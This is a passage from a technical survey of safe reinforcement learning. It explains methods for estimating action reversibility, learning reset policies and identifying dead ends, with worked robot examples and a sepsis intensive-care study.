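Counting pairs of visits shows why ψ(s′, s) is at least α/2, where α is the probability that the agent ever gets from s′ back to s. If the agent keeps visiting both states forever, each comes first equally often, so ψ(s′, s) is 1/2, which is at least α/2. If it visits only s forever, nearly all visits to s come after those to s′, so ψ(s′, s) is 1. If it visits only s′ forever, it cannot get back to s, so α is 0 and the bound holds trivially.

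That leaves the case where the agent eventually stops visiting both. Let m and m′ be the probabilities that a trajectory ever reaches s and s′, and let g be the probability of getting from s to s′. Over many trajectories, the number of pairs with s′ first is proportional to m′α, and the number with s first is proportional to mg, with the same constant. Therefore

$$\psi_\pi(s',s) = \frac{m'\alpha}{m'\alpha + m g} \ge \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha} \ge \frac{\alpha}{2}$$

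The first inequality holds because reaching s and then s′ is one way of reaching s′, so mg cannot exceed m′. Averaging over the possible states s′ gives the theorem.

Suppose the mug starts every day at the centre, and the robot always pushes when the mug is at the centre and pulls when it is at the edge, until it falls. The probability of getting from the edge back to the centre is 0.9, so ψ(edge, centre) is 0.9/1.9, or about 0.47. The floor never comes before the centre, so it contributes 0. The push scores 0.8 × 0.47, or about 0.38, just above half of its true return probability of 0.72.

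The inequality guarantees that an action scoring below 0.1 has a return probability below 0.2 for the agent, but an action can score high even when the agent can rarely undo it. Suppose a pull from the edge succeeds only one time in ten and otherwise knocks the mug down. The robot can then undo a push with a probability of only 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. But if every day starts with the mug at the edge, the mug has always been at the edge before it reaches the centre. ψ(edge, centre) is then 0.56 and the push scores 0.44, higher than in the original example, where the robot could usually undo it.

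The theorem doesn't limit how often the check allows an action that the agent can't undo, which is the worse error for a safety check. It also applies to the exact value of ψ over unlimited time, whereas the agent has a network's estimate from a limited window.

### What random exploration adds

The theorem concerns the policy that produced the recordings, but the degree of reversibility defined earlier depends on the best policy there is. Grinsztajn and colleagues connect the two by assuming that the agent is somewhat random and takes every action in every state with probability at least ρ. If some policy can undo an action within K steps with probability φ_K(s, a), the agent will make the same K choices by luck with probability at least ρ^K. Combined with the theorem, this gives

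$$\bar\varphi_\pi(s,a) \ge \frac{\rho^K}{2}\,\varphi_K(s,a)$$

A score below ρ^K/2 therefore proves that no policy is certain to undo the action within K steps. Grinsztajn and colleagues consider the assumption mild because an agent that acts at random a fraction ε of the time satisfies it, with ρ equal to ε divided by the number of actions.

The assumption may be mild, but it sets very low limits on the score. With 10 percent random exploration and four actions, ρ is 0.025. For a return that takes three steps, the score must be below 0.025³/2, about 8 in a million, to prove anything. For the Sokoban push that takes 17 moves to undo, the limit is about 3 × 10⁻²⁸. Even if the agent always acts at random, ρ is only 0.25 and the 17-move limit is about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. No classifier trained on a finite number of trajectories can measure probabilities that small.

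The experiments that refuse actions use thresholds between 0.1 and 0.4, so the guarantee cannot explain the experiments' success. The bound assumes that the agent returns to an earlier state only through a series of unlikely accidents. In real recordings, the agent often returns for other reasons, and a network can probably apply what it learned about one box and one wall to other boxes and walls. One has to test whether that happens in a given environment.

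### Penalising irreversible steps

Grinsztajn and colleagues use the estimates in two ways. Reversibility-aware exploration (RAE) changes the reward by adding a penalty whenever the estimated precedence of a step passes the threshold. The agent can still take the step if the gain is large enough.

Grinsztajn and colleagues first tested RAE on Cartpole, a standard task in which a cart moves left or right to balance a pole. The agent normally gets a reward of 1 for every step the pole stays up, to a maximum of 200. They removed this reward, leaving only penalties for steps that looked irreversible. The classifier learned at the same time as the agent, which used PPO, a common algorithm that improves a policy in small increments. At first there were no penalties, because the classifier had learned nothing. The penalties grew while the agent was still moving at random, then shrank as it learned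 to avoid them. By then it was balancing the pole for the full 200 steps.

This result is striking for an agent without a task reward, but the task suits the method unusually well because balancing a pole consists of staying where one can still recover. Cartpole also ends the episode when the pole leans too far, so the recordings never contain anything after a steep lean. This makes steep leans look irreversible, which is a form of implicit supervision. The agent could also have learned from the penalties to end each episode quickly, a danger Grinsztajn and colleagues mention, but it did not.

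The second test, Turf, is closer to a typical side-effect problem. An agent has to reach a goal on the other side of a lawn. Grass turns brown permanently when the agent steps on it, while a less direct stone path stays unchanged. The reward depends on reaching the goal and does not depend on the grass. After 500,000 steps of training, an ordinary PPO agent walked over the grass, while one with RAE kept to the path. However, nothing else in Turf changes permanently, so avoiding irreversible change was the same as protecting the grass.

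Sokoban is harder, because only about 1 percent of actions are irreversible and many of the others take a long detour to undo. Grinsztajn and colleagues added RAE to IMPALA, a model-free agent that gathers experience on many machines in parallel, and compared it with plain IMPALA on 1,000 levels, averaging over five runs. The agent with RAE scored higher and eventually solved nearly all the levels. Random early moves often get a box stuck, and the agent then learns little from the rest of the episode. The penalty made this happen less often.

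Grinsztajn and colleagues also report that the reversibility estimates were highly accurate. When 99 percent of actions are reversible, a classifier that labeled every action reversible would be 99 percent accurate, so the improved scores are better evidence than this accuracy.

Ferret estimates that about half of all Sokoban levels require at least one irreversible action, for example because a target lies next to a wall. An agent that solves nearly all levels must therefore take such actions when needed. That is desirable in a puzzle, but it means RAE gives no assurance that an agent will avoid an irreversible harm if the reward for causing it is high enough. In an outside test by Xie and colleagues, RAE with an added rule for requesting help learned less per intervention than their own method, which uses some reversibility labels.

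### Refusing them

The second method, reversibility-aware control (RAC), filters the policy's actions before they are executed. It estimates how reversible each proposed action is, and if the score is below β, it rejects the action and draws another from the policy until one passes. Because RAC must score an action before it happens, it has no next observation to compare with the current one. It therefore trains an additional network to predict, from the current observation and an action, the score that the precedence classifier would give to the result.

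In RAC, β is a minimum level of reversibility, so a higher value is stricter. When the agent visits two states equally often in either order, their score is 0.5, so useful thresholds lie below 0.5.

To test RAC over long periods, Grinsztajn and colleagues raised the time limit in Cartpole from 200 steps to 50,000. They first trained the estimator on trajectories from a random policy, which kept the pole up for 20 steps on average. Then they ran a random policy again, with RAC rejecting some of its moves.

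| Agent | Steps with the pole up |
|---|---|
| Random policy | about 20 on average |
| DQN (Q-learning with a neural network) | 1,152 at most |
| M-DQN (a later refinement of DQN) | 2,801 at most |
| Random policy with RAC, β = 0.4 | 50,000, the time limit |

The random policy contributes almost nothing to this result. Cartpole has only two actions, so rejecting one means choosing the other, and a check that rejects the worse action can control the cart by itself. When the pole leans left, the estimator scores a move to the left as more reversible, and that move keeps the pole from falling. In a task with hundreds of possible actions, most of them harmless but useless, the same check would keep a random policy safe without accomplishing the task.

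The score also rose steeply between β = 0.1 and β = 0.4, so somebody has to find the right threshold. This can be done by trial and error in Cartpole, where a fallen pole does no harm, but with an expensive robot, one would find out that a threshold is too low by damaging the robot.

In Turf, Grinsztajn and colleagues again trained the estimator on a random agent's trajectories, set the threshold β to 0.2 and let a PPO agent learn the task under RAC. In ten runs, the agent reached the goal without spoiling any grass during training, although it learned more slowly than PPO alone. A higher threshold could have prevented it from learning the task.

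That record starts with the PPO agent, so it leaves out the random agent, which had to walk on grass before the estimator could learn that trampled grass stays brown. The random Cartpole policy likewise had to drop the pole about every 20 steps. As with the safety critic in SQRL, these accidents happened first, in a setting where they did little harm.

### When a habit looks irreversible

If an agent always does one thing before another, the classifier's training data contain only that order and don't show that the agent could have done it differently. Grinsztajn and colleagues acknowledge this problem. *Leveraging Time Irreversibility with Order-Contrastive Pre-training* (2021) gives conditions under which predicting the order of events identifies exactly the features that change in only one direction. For yes-or-no features, some must never switch off once they are on, and every other change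 must be equally likely in both directions, a condition that an agent's habits violate.

The error can be large, as the mug robot shows. Suppose the robot always pushes the mug from the centre, but at the edge it pulls with probability 0.025 per step and otherwise leaves the mug alone. Each day starts with the mug at the centre and lasts ten steps. In most recordings the mug goes to the edge and stays there, so the push gets an empirical reversibility of about 0.07. At a threshold of 0.2, RAC would reject the push as irreversible, even though a robot that tried to undo it could do so with probability 0.72. If the days had no time limit, the robot would eventually pull every mug that reached the edge, and the score would rise to 0.38. Occasional random pulls therefore correct the error only if the recordings are long enough for them to happen.

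Grinsztajn and colleagues reply that their agents' policies keep changing as they learn, and that the training objective rewards some randomness. They argue that together these reduce the risk of mistaking one policy's quirks for facts about the world. Sorstkins and colleagues are less confident and expect systematic errors whenever the policy is nearly deterministic or fails to revisit some situations. Their replacement, which records how often the agent actually returns after each action, still depends on what the agent happens to do.

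The experiments do little to settle this. Both tests of RAC used recordings of random behaviour, the remedy Rahaman and colleagues had chosen, so no habits could have formed. Reward-free Cartpole is a better test of the reply because the classifier learned from the agent's own changing policy. But a cart balancing a pole constantly rocks back and forth, so it supplies plenty of examples in both directions. The hard case would be an agent that has settled into one efficient routine, which is what training usually aims to produce.

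If RAC keeps learning while it is in control, a mistake of this kind can also keep itself from being corrected. Once RAC blocks the push, the mug stays at the centre and the robot never gets to try pulling it back, so no new recording can show that the push was reversible.

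## How does a policy trained to go back warn of states with no return?

In the last example, the push looked irreversible because the robot hardly ever pulled the mug back. A robot that practised the way back would have the missing data. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea with two policies that take turns. The forward policy learns the task, and the backward policy, or reset policy, learns to return to the starting region. Each successful return avoids a hard reset. The backward policy's Q-values also serve as a warning, because they should be low for any action it cannot undo.

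### Checking each action against the way back

Leave No Trace repeats the following cycle:

1. The forward policy proposes an action a in the current state s.
2. The agent looks up Q_reset(s, a), the sum of rewards that the backward policy can expect if it takes over after this action.
3. If that value reaches a threshold Q_min, the agent carries out the action, and the forward policy learns from the result. Otherwise the agent drops the action and the backward policy takes control at once. Eysenbach and colleagues call this an early abort.
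4. The backward policy also takes over when the forward policy runs out of time. It then has an episode of its own in which to get back, and it learns from that episode.
5. If the last N backward episodes all ended outside a chosen set of acceptable start states, the agent requests a hard reset.

Suppose the backward policy receives a reward of 1 when the mug is back at the centre and 0 otherwise, its episode ends there, and there is no discounting. Its rewards then add up to 1 if the mug gets back and to 0 if it does not, so their expected sum is the probability of getting back. For a push from the centre, that is

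$$Q_{\text{reset}}(\text{centre},\text{push}) = 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.72$$

Pushing from the centre scores 0.72, so a threshold of 0.8 blocks it and a threshold of 0.7 allows it. Pulling from the edge scores 0.9 and passes both. The lower threshold doesn't limit how many times the robot can push from the centre, because the score doesn't depend on earlier pushes.

The score equals the push's degree of reversibility only because this backward policy has already learned to pull. While the policy is still learning, it is less likely to get back, so the correct Q-value is lower. Correct Q-values therefore never overstate how reversible an action is, whereas a precedence score can be high for an action that the agent can rarely undo. As the backward policy improves, more actions pass the check.

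But if the backward policy has never pulled a mug, the correct score for the push is close to 0. An agent that blocks the push then never gets to practise pulling the mug back, which is the same problem as with RAC. The robot has to try a few pushes before it knows that it can undo them.

### Using several Q-functions

A neural network's estimate for an unfamiliar state can be far too high or too low. Leave No Trace therefore trains an ensemble of Q-functions that start from different random weights. Their estimates tend to differ where the agent has little data. Eysenbach and colleagues compared three rules for using these estimates to decide when to abort. The optimistic rule aborts only if all the estimates are below the threshold, the average rule aborts if their mean is below it, and the pessimistic rule aborts if any single estimate is below it.

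Suppose five Q-functions score the push at 0.85, 0.75, 0.70, 0.65 and 0.65. The optimistic rule uses the highest score, 0.85, and allows the push at a threshold of 0.8. The average rule uses the mean, 0.72, so it blocks the push at 0.8 but allows it at 0.7. The pessimistic rule uses the lowest score, 0.65, and blocks the push at both thresholds.

In a small gridworld, where the agent moves from square to square, only agents using the optimistic rule explored efficiently. At higher thresholds, agents using the other two rules never solved the task. In the larger simulations, the choice of rule made little difference, and Eysenbach and colleagues used the pessimistic rule with 20 Q-functions by default. Using an ensemble mattered more. In a task where a robot arm pushes a puck, an agent with a single Q-function failed to learn and still needed many hard resets.

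### Fewer hard resets in simulation

Some squares of the gridworld were traps that the agent could leave only by a hard reset. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut hard resets by 78 percent without increasing the number of steps needed to solve the task. This is the median of ten runs with different random seeds.

A second gridworld had two equally good goals, one of which was a trap. Early aborts kept the agent out of the trap, so it went to the other goal. Leave No Trace assumes that some policy can get back from at least one of the highest-reward states. Clearing the table into the dishwasher rack breaks this assumption because the rack is out of the arm's reach. The final push has a return probability of 0, so any threshold above 0 stops the arm from finishing the job.

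The larger tests included the puck task ("pusher"), in which the arm can knock the puck out of reach, and "cliff cheetah", in which a simulated runner earns rewards for moving forward on ground that ends in a cliff after 14 metres. A fall did not end the episode, so the agent got no hint about safety from early termination. It stayed where it was until it requested a hard reset.

| Task and setting | Hard resets | Task reward |
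|---|---|---|
| Pusher, N = 2 | Half as many as with a reset after every episode | The same, reached somewhat later |
| Pusher, threshold raised to 80 | 33 percent fewer | Nearly the same |
| Pusher, N raised from 1 to 4 | From 36 to about 14 percent of those with a reset after every episode | Less than 25 percent lower |
| Cliff cheetah, N = 2 | About a tenth of those with a reset after every episode | Substantially higher |
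| Cliff cheetah, N raised | Close to none | Unchanged |

The runner received more reward with Leave No Trace because it spent less time stuck below the cliff. The results for N are weaker evidence of safety than those for the threshold, because a higher threshold changes which actions the agent takes. A higher N reduces requests for help even if accidents are just as frequent, since the agent spends more episodes stuck before each request. All these figures are medians over five runs, excluding runs that never solved the task, though in most experiments every run solved it.

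Leave No Trace can help even when nothing is irreversible. In one task, the agent swings a ball on a string into a cup. Once an agent with only a forward policy and no resets had caught the ball, it kept the ball in the cup because that earned the full reward, so it never learned to catch a ball hanging below the cup. In peg insertion, Eysenbach and colleagues swapped the usual roles, so that the forward policy removed the peg from the hole and the backward policy put it back. Early aborts happened close to the hole at first, which gave the backward policy easy starting points, and further away as it improved. The backward policy learned to insert the peg and stopped needing hard resets after about a million steps, while an agent that practised only insertion never learned it.

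### How many failures before asking for help?

Counting failed returns is a crude test for an irreversible state, because a backward policy can also fail through lack of skill. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge this and advise choosing N, the number of failed returns that triggers a hard reset, according to how burdensome a hard reset is. In Xie and colleagues' method, the agent instead requests help when a classifier labels the state irreversible, which took fewer interventions in their tests. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) made resetting an action that the agent could choose at any step, and the final reward was often similar to that with fixed resets.

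A trial on a real robot gives some reason to doubt the counting rule. *Practice Is Not Free* (Telrandhe and Sharma, 2026) used a small arm with one policy that places a cube in a tray and another that takes it out. It compared requesting help after two consecutive failures with requesting help only when the cube is out of reach. Placing succeeded in 8 of 13 attempts made straight after a failed one, and in 28 of 47 attempts overall. A failure therefore did not predict that the next attempt would fail too, and stopping after two failures saved no robot time. The trial covered only 51 minutes of robot time, and neither policy was learning, so it does not show how the rule would work with a backward policy that is still improving.

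### The reset reward as a source of safety information

Leave No Trace needs no safety labels, but a designer has to write a reset reward for each task. For the pusher, the reward depended on the puck's distance from its starting place. For cliff cheetah, it combined the distance from the start, a penalty for large control signals and an indicator of whether the runner was standing. The standing indicator is implicit supervision, because it reflects the designer's judgment that lying on the ground is bad.

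With a reward like this, the Q-value is no longer a probability. Eysenbach and colleagues scaled rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and used γ = 0.99, so a Q-value could approach 100. Their default threshold was 10. A Q-value can exceed this threshold either if the agent gets back after 229 steps and then receives the full reward forever, or if it receives just over 0.1 at every step and never gets back. They counted a state as an acceptable start only if its reset reward exceeded 0.7.

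### Examples of the start instead of a reward

*Automating Reinforcement Learning with Example-based Resets* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2022) does without the hand-designed reward. Every forward episode begins in a start state, which the agent saves as an example. A classifier learns to distinguish actions that lead to such states from the agent's other experience. If its output is C, then C/(1 − C) estimates the probability that the backward policy will reach a start state. An output of 0.5 gives an estimate of 1, and an output of 0.2 gives 0.25. The agent aborts if the average estimate from five classifiers falls below 0.1, or 0.05 in the cliff tasks.

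This probability is discounted, so it also depends on how long the return takes. If the backward policy is certain to get back after T steps and stay there, the estimate should be γ^T. With γ = 0.99, a certain return in 229 steps scores about 0.1, the same as a one-in-ten chance of getting back immediately. The threshold therefore limits both how far the agent may go and how much risk it may take. In cliff cheetah, a higher threshold kept the runner closer to its starting point.

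Kim and colleagues compared their method with two versions of Leave No Trace, one with hand-designed reset rewards and one with a reward of only 0 or 1. The table shows the number of hard resets, with the average task return during training in brackets. All figures are averages over five runs.

| Task | Leave No Trace, hand-designed reward | Example-based resets | Leave No Trace, 0/1 reward |
|---|---|---|---|
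| Catch the ball | 276 (10.4) | 331 (19.5) | 358 (5.5) |
| Throw the ball | 359 (33.3) | 1,231 (17.8) | 1,527 (31.7) |
| Insert the peg | 251 (30.5) | 343 (29.2) | 7,175 (1.6) |
| Remove the peg | 1,714 (44.6) | 2,525 (30.3) | 7,407 (0.5) |
| Cliff cheetah | 835 (4.8) | 371 (2.0) | 765 (3.0) |
| Cliff walker | 1,195 (6.7) | 1,305 (6.3) | 1,415 (0.0) |

The 0/1 reward, which makes the Q-value easiest to interpret, led to more hard resets than the examples did on every task. An untrained backward policy rarely reaches the start, so it rarely receives a reward to learn from. In cliff walker, the agent with this reward aborted almost immediately, and the forward policy took only 0.1 percent of all steps. About 95 percent of the agent's attempts to return succeeded, but only because it had barely left the start.

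Examples worked almost as well as a hand-designed reward for inserting the peg, but clearly worse for throwing the ball. They also did not stop the falls in the two cliff tasks, where hard resets continued throughout training because the forward policy earned more reward by moving closer to the edge and sometimes got past the check. An early abort carries no direct penalty for the forward policy, so it has little incentive to stay away from the edge.

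Kim and colleagues also trained a real robot arm from scratch to move a cup with a top-heavy stick in it. The task reward ignored the stick, so only the backward policy discouraged spilling it. After 80 minutes of training, spills had levelled off. However, someone had to choose to include in the arm's observations whether the stick was still in the cup. The agent also needs a signal when it has returned to the start, which Kim and colleagues hope to replace with a learned measure of the distance between states.

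### Returning to where an expert has been

The start is not always the best place to practise from. An agent that sometimes begins close to the goal finds the reward sooner and can then work backwards to harder starting points. In MEDAL, short for "matching expert distributions for autonomous learning", the backward policy therefore aims for any state that appears in a few demonstrations of the task. Sharma, Ahmad and Finn (2022), in *A State-Distribution Matching Approach to Non-Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, train a classifier C to tell demonstrated states from those that the backward policy visits, and use its output as the reward:

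$$r = -\log\big(1 - C(s')\big)$$

A state that the classifier rates 90 percent likely to come from a demonstration gives a reward of 2.3, and one rated 10 percent likely gives 0.1. The agent needs neither a hand-designed reset reward nor a signal that it has returned, because the two policies swap after a fixed number of steps.

Sharma and colleagues tested MEDAL on three simulated tasks, using 10 to 30 demonstrations per task of both doing and undoing it. In the hardest task, a robot arm had to insert a peg and could push it into places where it was hard to retrieve. MEDAL succeeded 40 percent of the time, averaged over five runs, while the four other methods without regular resets never succeeded. Ordinary training with a reset every few hundred steps succeeded every time. A later version, described in *Self-Improving Robots* (2023), also infers the task reward from the demonstrations.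 On real robots, it improved success rates by 30 to 70 percent over imitating the demonstrations alone.

MEDAL, however, does not check an action before the agent takes it, so it gives no warning of states with no return. The agent can also return to a demonstrated state without undoing what it did, since demonstrations of pushing a mug to the edge include states with the mug at the edge as well as at the centre. Sharma and colleagues suggest keeping the forward policy close to the demonstrated states when safety matters, but they did not test this.

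### Resets in newer robot systems

Several systems restore a scene in different ways. *Inverse Manipulation through Symbolic Planning and Residual Operator Learning* (2026) extracts a logical description of a task's effects from demonstrations, plans how to reverse those effects, and uses reinforcement learning only for what the plan cannot restore. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) pairs each hard task with its easier reverse. The policy for the reverse task restored the scene in 80 to 95 percent of cycles on real robots. In *ENPIRE* (2026), an AI agent restores the scene by calling ready-made manipulation skills.

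In *Find Something You Can't Do*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) question whether a robot should learn to restore the scene at all, arguing that a robot able to restore any scene would already have much of the skill it is supposed to be learning. In their system, a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, picks a task that is possible from the scene as the robot left it. In six hours, the robot completed 456 episodes, and a person had to restore the scene 30 times, mostly because an object had landed in an awkward position. The designers had provided the reversibility themselves by choosing eight tasks that form four pairs, such as opening and closing a drawer, in which each task undoes the other.

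A backward policy may also be too hard to train for large robot models. *CRONOS* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) trained one such model in simulation, with a reset every 2,560 steps. Adding practice at putting objects back, an idea taken from Leave No Trace, brought no improvement. The paper's explanation is that putting an object back is as hard to learn as the task itself, and that the robot can lose the object while practising. A script that reset the scene whenever an object fell off the table or out of reach raised success from 14 to 64 percent, but it read object positions directly from the simulator and used a hand-written definition of an unrecoverable scene. The experiment did not include early aborts, so it is evidence against learned resets but does not test whether a backward policy can warn of states with no return.

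### Accidents come first, and all count the same

Like SQRL and RAC, Leave No Trace cannot predict a danger until the agent has met it or something similar, as Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge. The agent has to fail to retrieve a fallen mug before it learns to give the push a lower score, so the method offers no protection against a harm that must not happen even once.

Leave No Trace tests its method only in simulation, where a program can compare the current state with the starting state exactly. A real robot has to judge from noisy sensors whether it has returned to the starting state. If its camera cannot see a crack in a mug, putting the cracked mug back where it started counts as a successful return.

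Leave No Trace also treats every hard reset as equally bad, although breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach. Even with a single cube, Telrandhe and Sharma recorded that a requested reset took a person 8.8 seconds on average, while one repair took 130 seconds. Their proposed scheduler weighs robot time, joint movement and human interventions, but it counts every intervention the same, whatever went wrong. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest giving each type of hard reset its own weight. Somebody would then have to list the ways the robot can fail and decide how bad each one is, which brings back some of the expert judgement that the method was meant to avoid.

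## How can Q-learning steer away from irreversible outcomes?

Even when designers cannot list every way a robot might fail, they can often tell whether an episode ended badly. A second Q-function, trained on these end-of-episode labels, can flag risky actions much earlier in the episode. *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) developed this idea for tasks with many dead ends, which are states where a bad ending is already certain but the agent keeps acting for a while.

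*A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that two actions can have the same immediate reward and cost even though only one of them leads to a dead end, so a rule that uses only immediate quantities cannot tell them apart. Designers usually cannot mark the dead ends in advance, and Kolobov and colleagues note that a planner has to infer them as it goes.

### Why a dead end is worth exactly −1

Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri (2020), in *Secure Exploration For Reinforcement Learning*, a patent application, set out the method in full. The second Q-function, Q_D, covers the same states and actions as the task but has its own reward, which is −1 when an episode ends badly and 0 at every other step. There is no discounting. The agent learns it by ordinary Q-learning:

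$$Q_D(s,a) \leftarrow Q_D(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r_D + \max_{a'} Q_D(s',a') - Q_D(s,a)\,\big]$$

An agent in a dead end will receive −1 exactly once whatever it does, so the state's value is −1. Conversely, if every action in a state has a value of −1, no action there can prevent a bad ending. These values don't depend on how long the bad ending takes to arrive. Discounting in SQRL, by contrast, gave a score of only 0.08 to a fall that was certain to happen seven steps later.

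In any other state, −Q_D is the lowest probability of a bad ending that the agent can achieve after taking the action. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, split it into three parts:

$$-Q_D^* = F_D + P_D + M_D$$

All four terms refer to the same state and action. F_D is the probability that the action immediately ends the episode badly, and P_D is the probability that it leads directly to a dead end. M_D is the probability that the agent avoids both of these now but the episode still ends badly later, even if the agent acts as safely as possible from then on. The asterisk marks the exact value, not a learned estimate.

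Suppose the mug robot receives a reward of −1 if the mug is on the floor in the evening and 0 otherwise. The floor then has a value of −1 as soon as the mug lands there. The edge has a value of 0, because the robot can leave the mug alone. A push from the centre therefore has a value of 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 0 = −0.2.

### Capping the probability of an action

The agent uses these values to limit how often it chooses each action. If π(s, a) is the probability of choosing a in s, the rule is

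$$\pi(s,a) \le 1 + Q_D^*(s,a)$$

The right-hand side, which caps the probability of choosing an action, is the best available chance of avoiding a bad ending after that action. Suppose an action leads straight to a dead end or a bad ending with probability at least p. Because M_D cannot be negative, −Q_D is at least p, so the cap is at most 1 − p. An agent that obeys the cap chooses an action with an 80 percent risk at most 20 percent of the time, and never chooses one that is certain to end badly.

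The push has a cap of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 but a degree of reversibility of 0.72, because reversing it also requires a successful pull, which multiplies the 0.8 by 0.9. If the owner wanted the mug back at the centre by evening, an edge position would be worth −0.1 and the push −0.28, so the cap would be 1 − 0.28 = 0.72, the same as the degree of reversibility. The two numbers can also differ much more. If the task is to clear the table, dropping the mug into the dishwasher rack has a degree of reversibility of 0 but a cap of 1, so the robot is free to finish the job.

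A cap is an upper limit, so the agent still needs a policy that stays within it. Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri propose a "secured random walk", which chooses each action with probability proportional to its cap. At the centre, the robot would push with probability 0.8/1.8, or about 0.44, and leave the mug alone otherwise. In a very dangerous state, the caps can add up to less than 1, and then no policy can satisfy them all.

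The secured random walk does well when mistakes are certain to be fatal. In a test game, an agent had to cross a bridge one square wide, and any step off it began a fall of random length. An agent using ordinary exploration could need millions of episodes to learn to cross bridges of 11 to 15 squares, while one using the secured random walk learned to cross 25 squares in fewer than 3,000. Once the steps off the bridge have a value of −1, their cap is 0, so the agent stops taking them and no longer spends time falling.

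In the mug example, each mistake only risks the mug falling off the table, but the risk accumulates. If the robot pushes and pulls as often as the caps allow, with probability 0.8 at the centre and 0.9 at the edge, the chance that the mug is still on the table after 20 steps is about 6 percent. Each cap is calculated as if the robot will act as safely as possible from the next step on, but it does not. Like most checks on single actions, the caps do not limit how often the robot repeats a risk.

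The agent also has to experience bad endings before it can learn to avoid them. Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri start every Q_D at 0, a "presumption of innocence" that sets each action's initial cap to 1. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) tries to avoid early accidents by confining exploration to a set of safe states, but somebody has to define that set beforehand, whereas dead-end values only require somebody to identify the bad endings. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) uses a similar value to decide when a recovery policy should take over.

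### Looking for dead ends in intensive care

Existing records may already include irreversible outcomes. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues searched the records of 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis for medical dead ends, conditions from which a patient will die whatever the treatment. All the patients had been in one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012, and 1,881 of them died. Each record was a series of four-hour steps with 44 measurements, such as heart rate and blood pressure. At each step, doctors had in effect chosen one of 25 treatments, each combining one of five dose levels of intravenous fluid with one of five dose levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

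One neural network summarised each patient's history as a state. Another learned Q_D, using a reward of −1 for death, and a third learned Q_R, using a reward of +1 for recovery, as a cross-check. The researchers trained the networks on 75 percent of the patients, validated them on 5 percent and tested them on 20 percent. A treatment got a red flag if its Q_D was at or below −0.25 and its Q_R was at or below 0.75. A state got a red flag if its median values over all 25 treatments met both thresholds. The table shows how often red flags appeared in the test group.

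| Hours before the recorded end | Treatments flagged, patients who died | Treatments flagged, survivors | States flagged, patients who died | States flagged, survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 2.7% | 0.7% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| 24 | 12.2% | 0.6% | 10.6% | 0.1% |
| 8 | 13.4% | 0.6% | 17.8% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 20.1% | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.3% |

False alarms were rare, even though the test group had over nine times as many survivors as deaths. Four hours before the end, the state flags marked roughly 60 patients who died and 8 who survived. But they missed more than three quarters of the deaths. Fatemi and colleagues expect such misses because Q-learning with neural networks tends to overestimate values, which makes a patient's prospects look better than they are.

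Fatemi and colleagues also warn that a red flag is not a mathematical dead end. A dead end has a value of −1 under every treatment, whereas a red flag requires only that the value of the median treatment fall to −0.25. If the estimates were exact, a patient given that treatment, and the best possible care afterwards, would have a 25 percent risk of death. The thresholds were chosen to best balance false alarms against misses. The estimated values do fall as death approaches, but that doesn't prove that any particular patient was beyond help.

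The claim about treatments is harder to support. Fatemi and colleagues aligned the records of 151 patients, 74 of whom died, by the time of each patient's first flag. Before the flag, those who died and those who survived had similar values and similar scores on a standard scale of organ failure, but the two groups diverged afterwards. The values had begun to drop four to eight hours before the flag, just as doctors sharply increased fluids and vasopressors, and the networks gave higher values to other available treatments. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that the choice of treatment may have contributed to the decline. But doctors also treat patients more aggressively when they are getting worse, possibly for reasons missing from the 44 measurements. The researchers had no data from a second hospital and did not ask clinicians to review the flagged treatments.

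The method needs no expert to label treatments or conditions as dangerous. It learns instead from each patient's recorded outcome, a single label per stay that hospitals already collect. These outcomes are still implicit supervision, and they contain human judgement. "Death" here means the last record before an imminent death, including cases where staff disconnected life support or the patient asked to stop treatment. If doctors withdraw care because they consider a condition hopeless, patients in that condition will die, and the networks will learn that it is hopeless whether or not the doctors were right.

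Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023), in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, considered the original estimates too optimistic because they average over good and bad outcomes. Their version estimates the full distribution of outcomes and averages only the worst part. It gave warnings 10 hours earlier on average and detected 20 percent more cases. Some of this gain follows from the definition, since a worst-case average is never higher than the ordinary average. Using the worst-case average also makes risky actions harder to distinguish from hopeless ones. For example, pulling the mug back from the edge fails one time in ten, so its ordinary value is −0.1. In the worst tenth of outcomes the mug always falls, so its worst-case value is −1, the same as a dead end.

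### Penalties and rollbacks in the Q-update

Dead-end values keep danger separate from the task reward. Other methods, such as Xie and colleagues' penalty for irreversible states, put it into the task's own Q-values. Sorstkins and colleagues do this without a classifier, because their agent records whether it actually gets back to where it was. Each step works as follows:

1. The agent takes action a in state s and adds the pair to a list, with a deadline K steps ahead.
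2. If it is in s again by the deadline, the result y is 1. Otherwise y is 0.
3. The result updates a running average Φ(s, a), which starts at a chosen value and estimates the probability of returning within K steps:

$$\Phi(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha_\Phi)\,\Phi(s,a) + \alpha_\Phi\, y$$

4. The agent subtracts a penalty λ(1 − Φ(s, a)) from the reward for the action, so actions that it rarely reverses earn less.
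5. It adds the discounted value of the best next action to this reduced reward. If the total is no higher than T times the current estimate Q(s, a), the method makes the Q-update larger by a factor P and puts the agent back in s. This last operation is a rollback.

Sorstkins and colleagues tested the method in two small simulated worlds. In CliffWalking, an agent crosses a 4 by 12 grid with a cliff along the bottom, between the start and the goal. The agent receives a reward of -1 for each step and -100 for a fall, which also sends it back to the start. In Taxi, the agent drives around a 5 by 5 grid to pick up and deliver a passenger. It receives a reward of -1 for each step, -10 for an illegal pick-up or drop-off, and 20 for a delivery.

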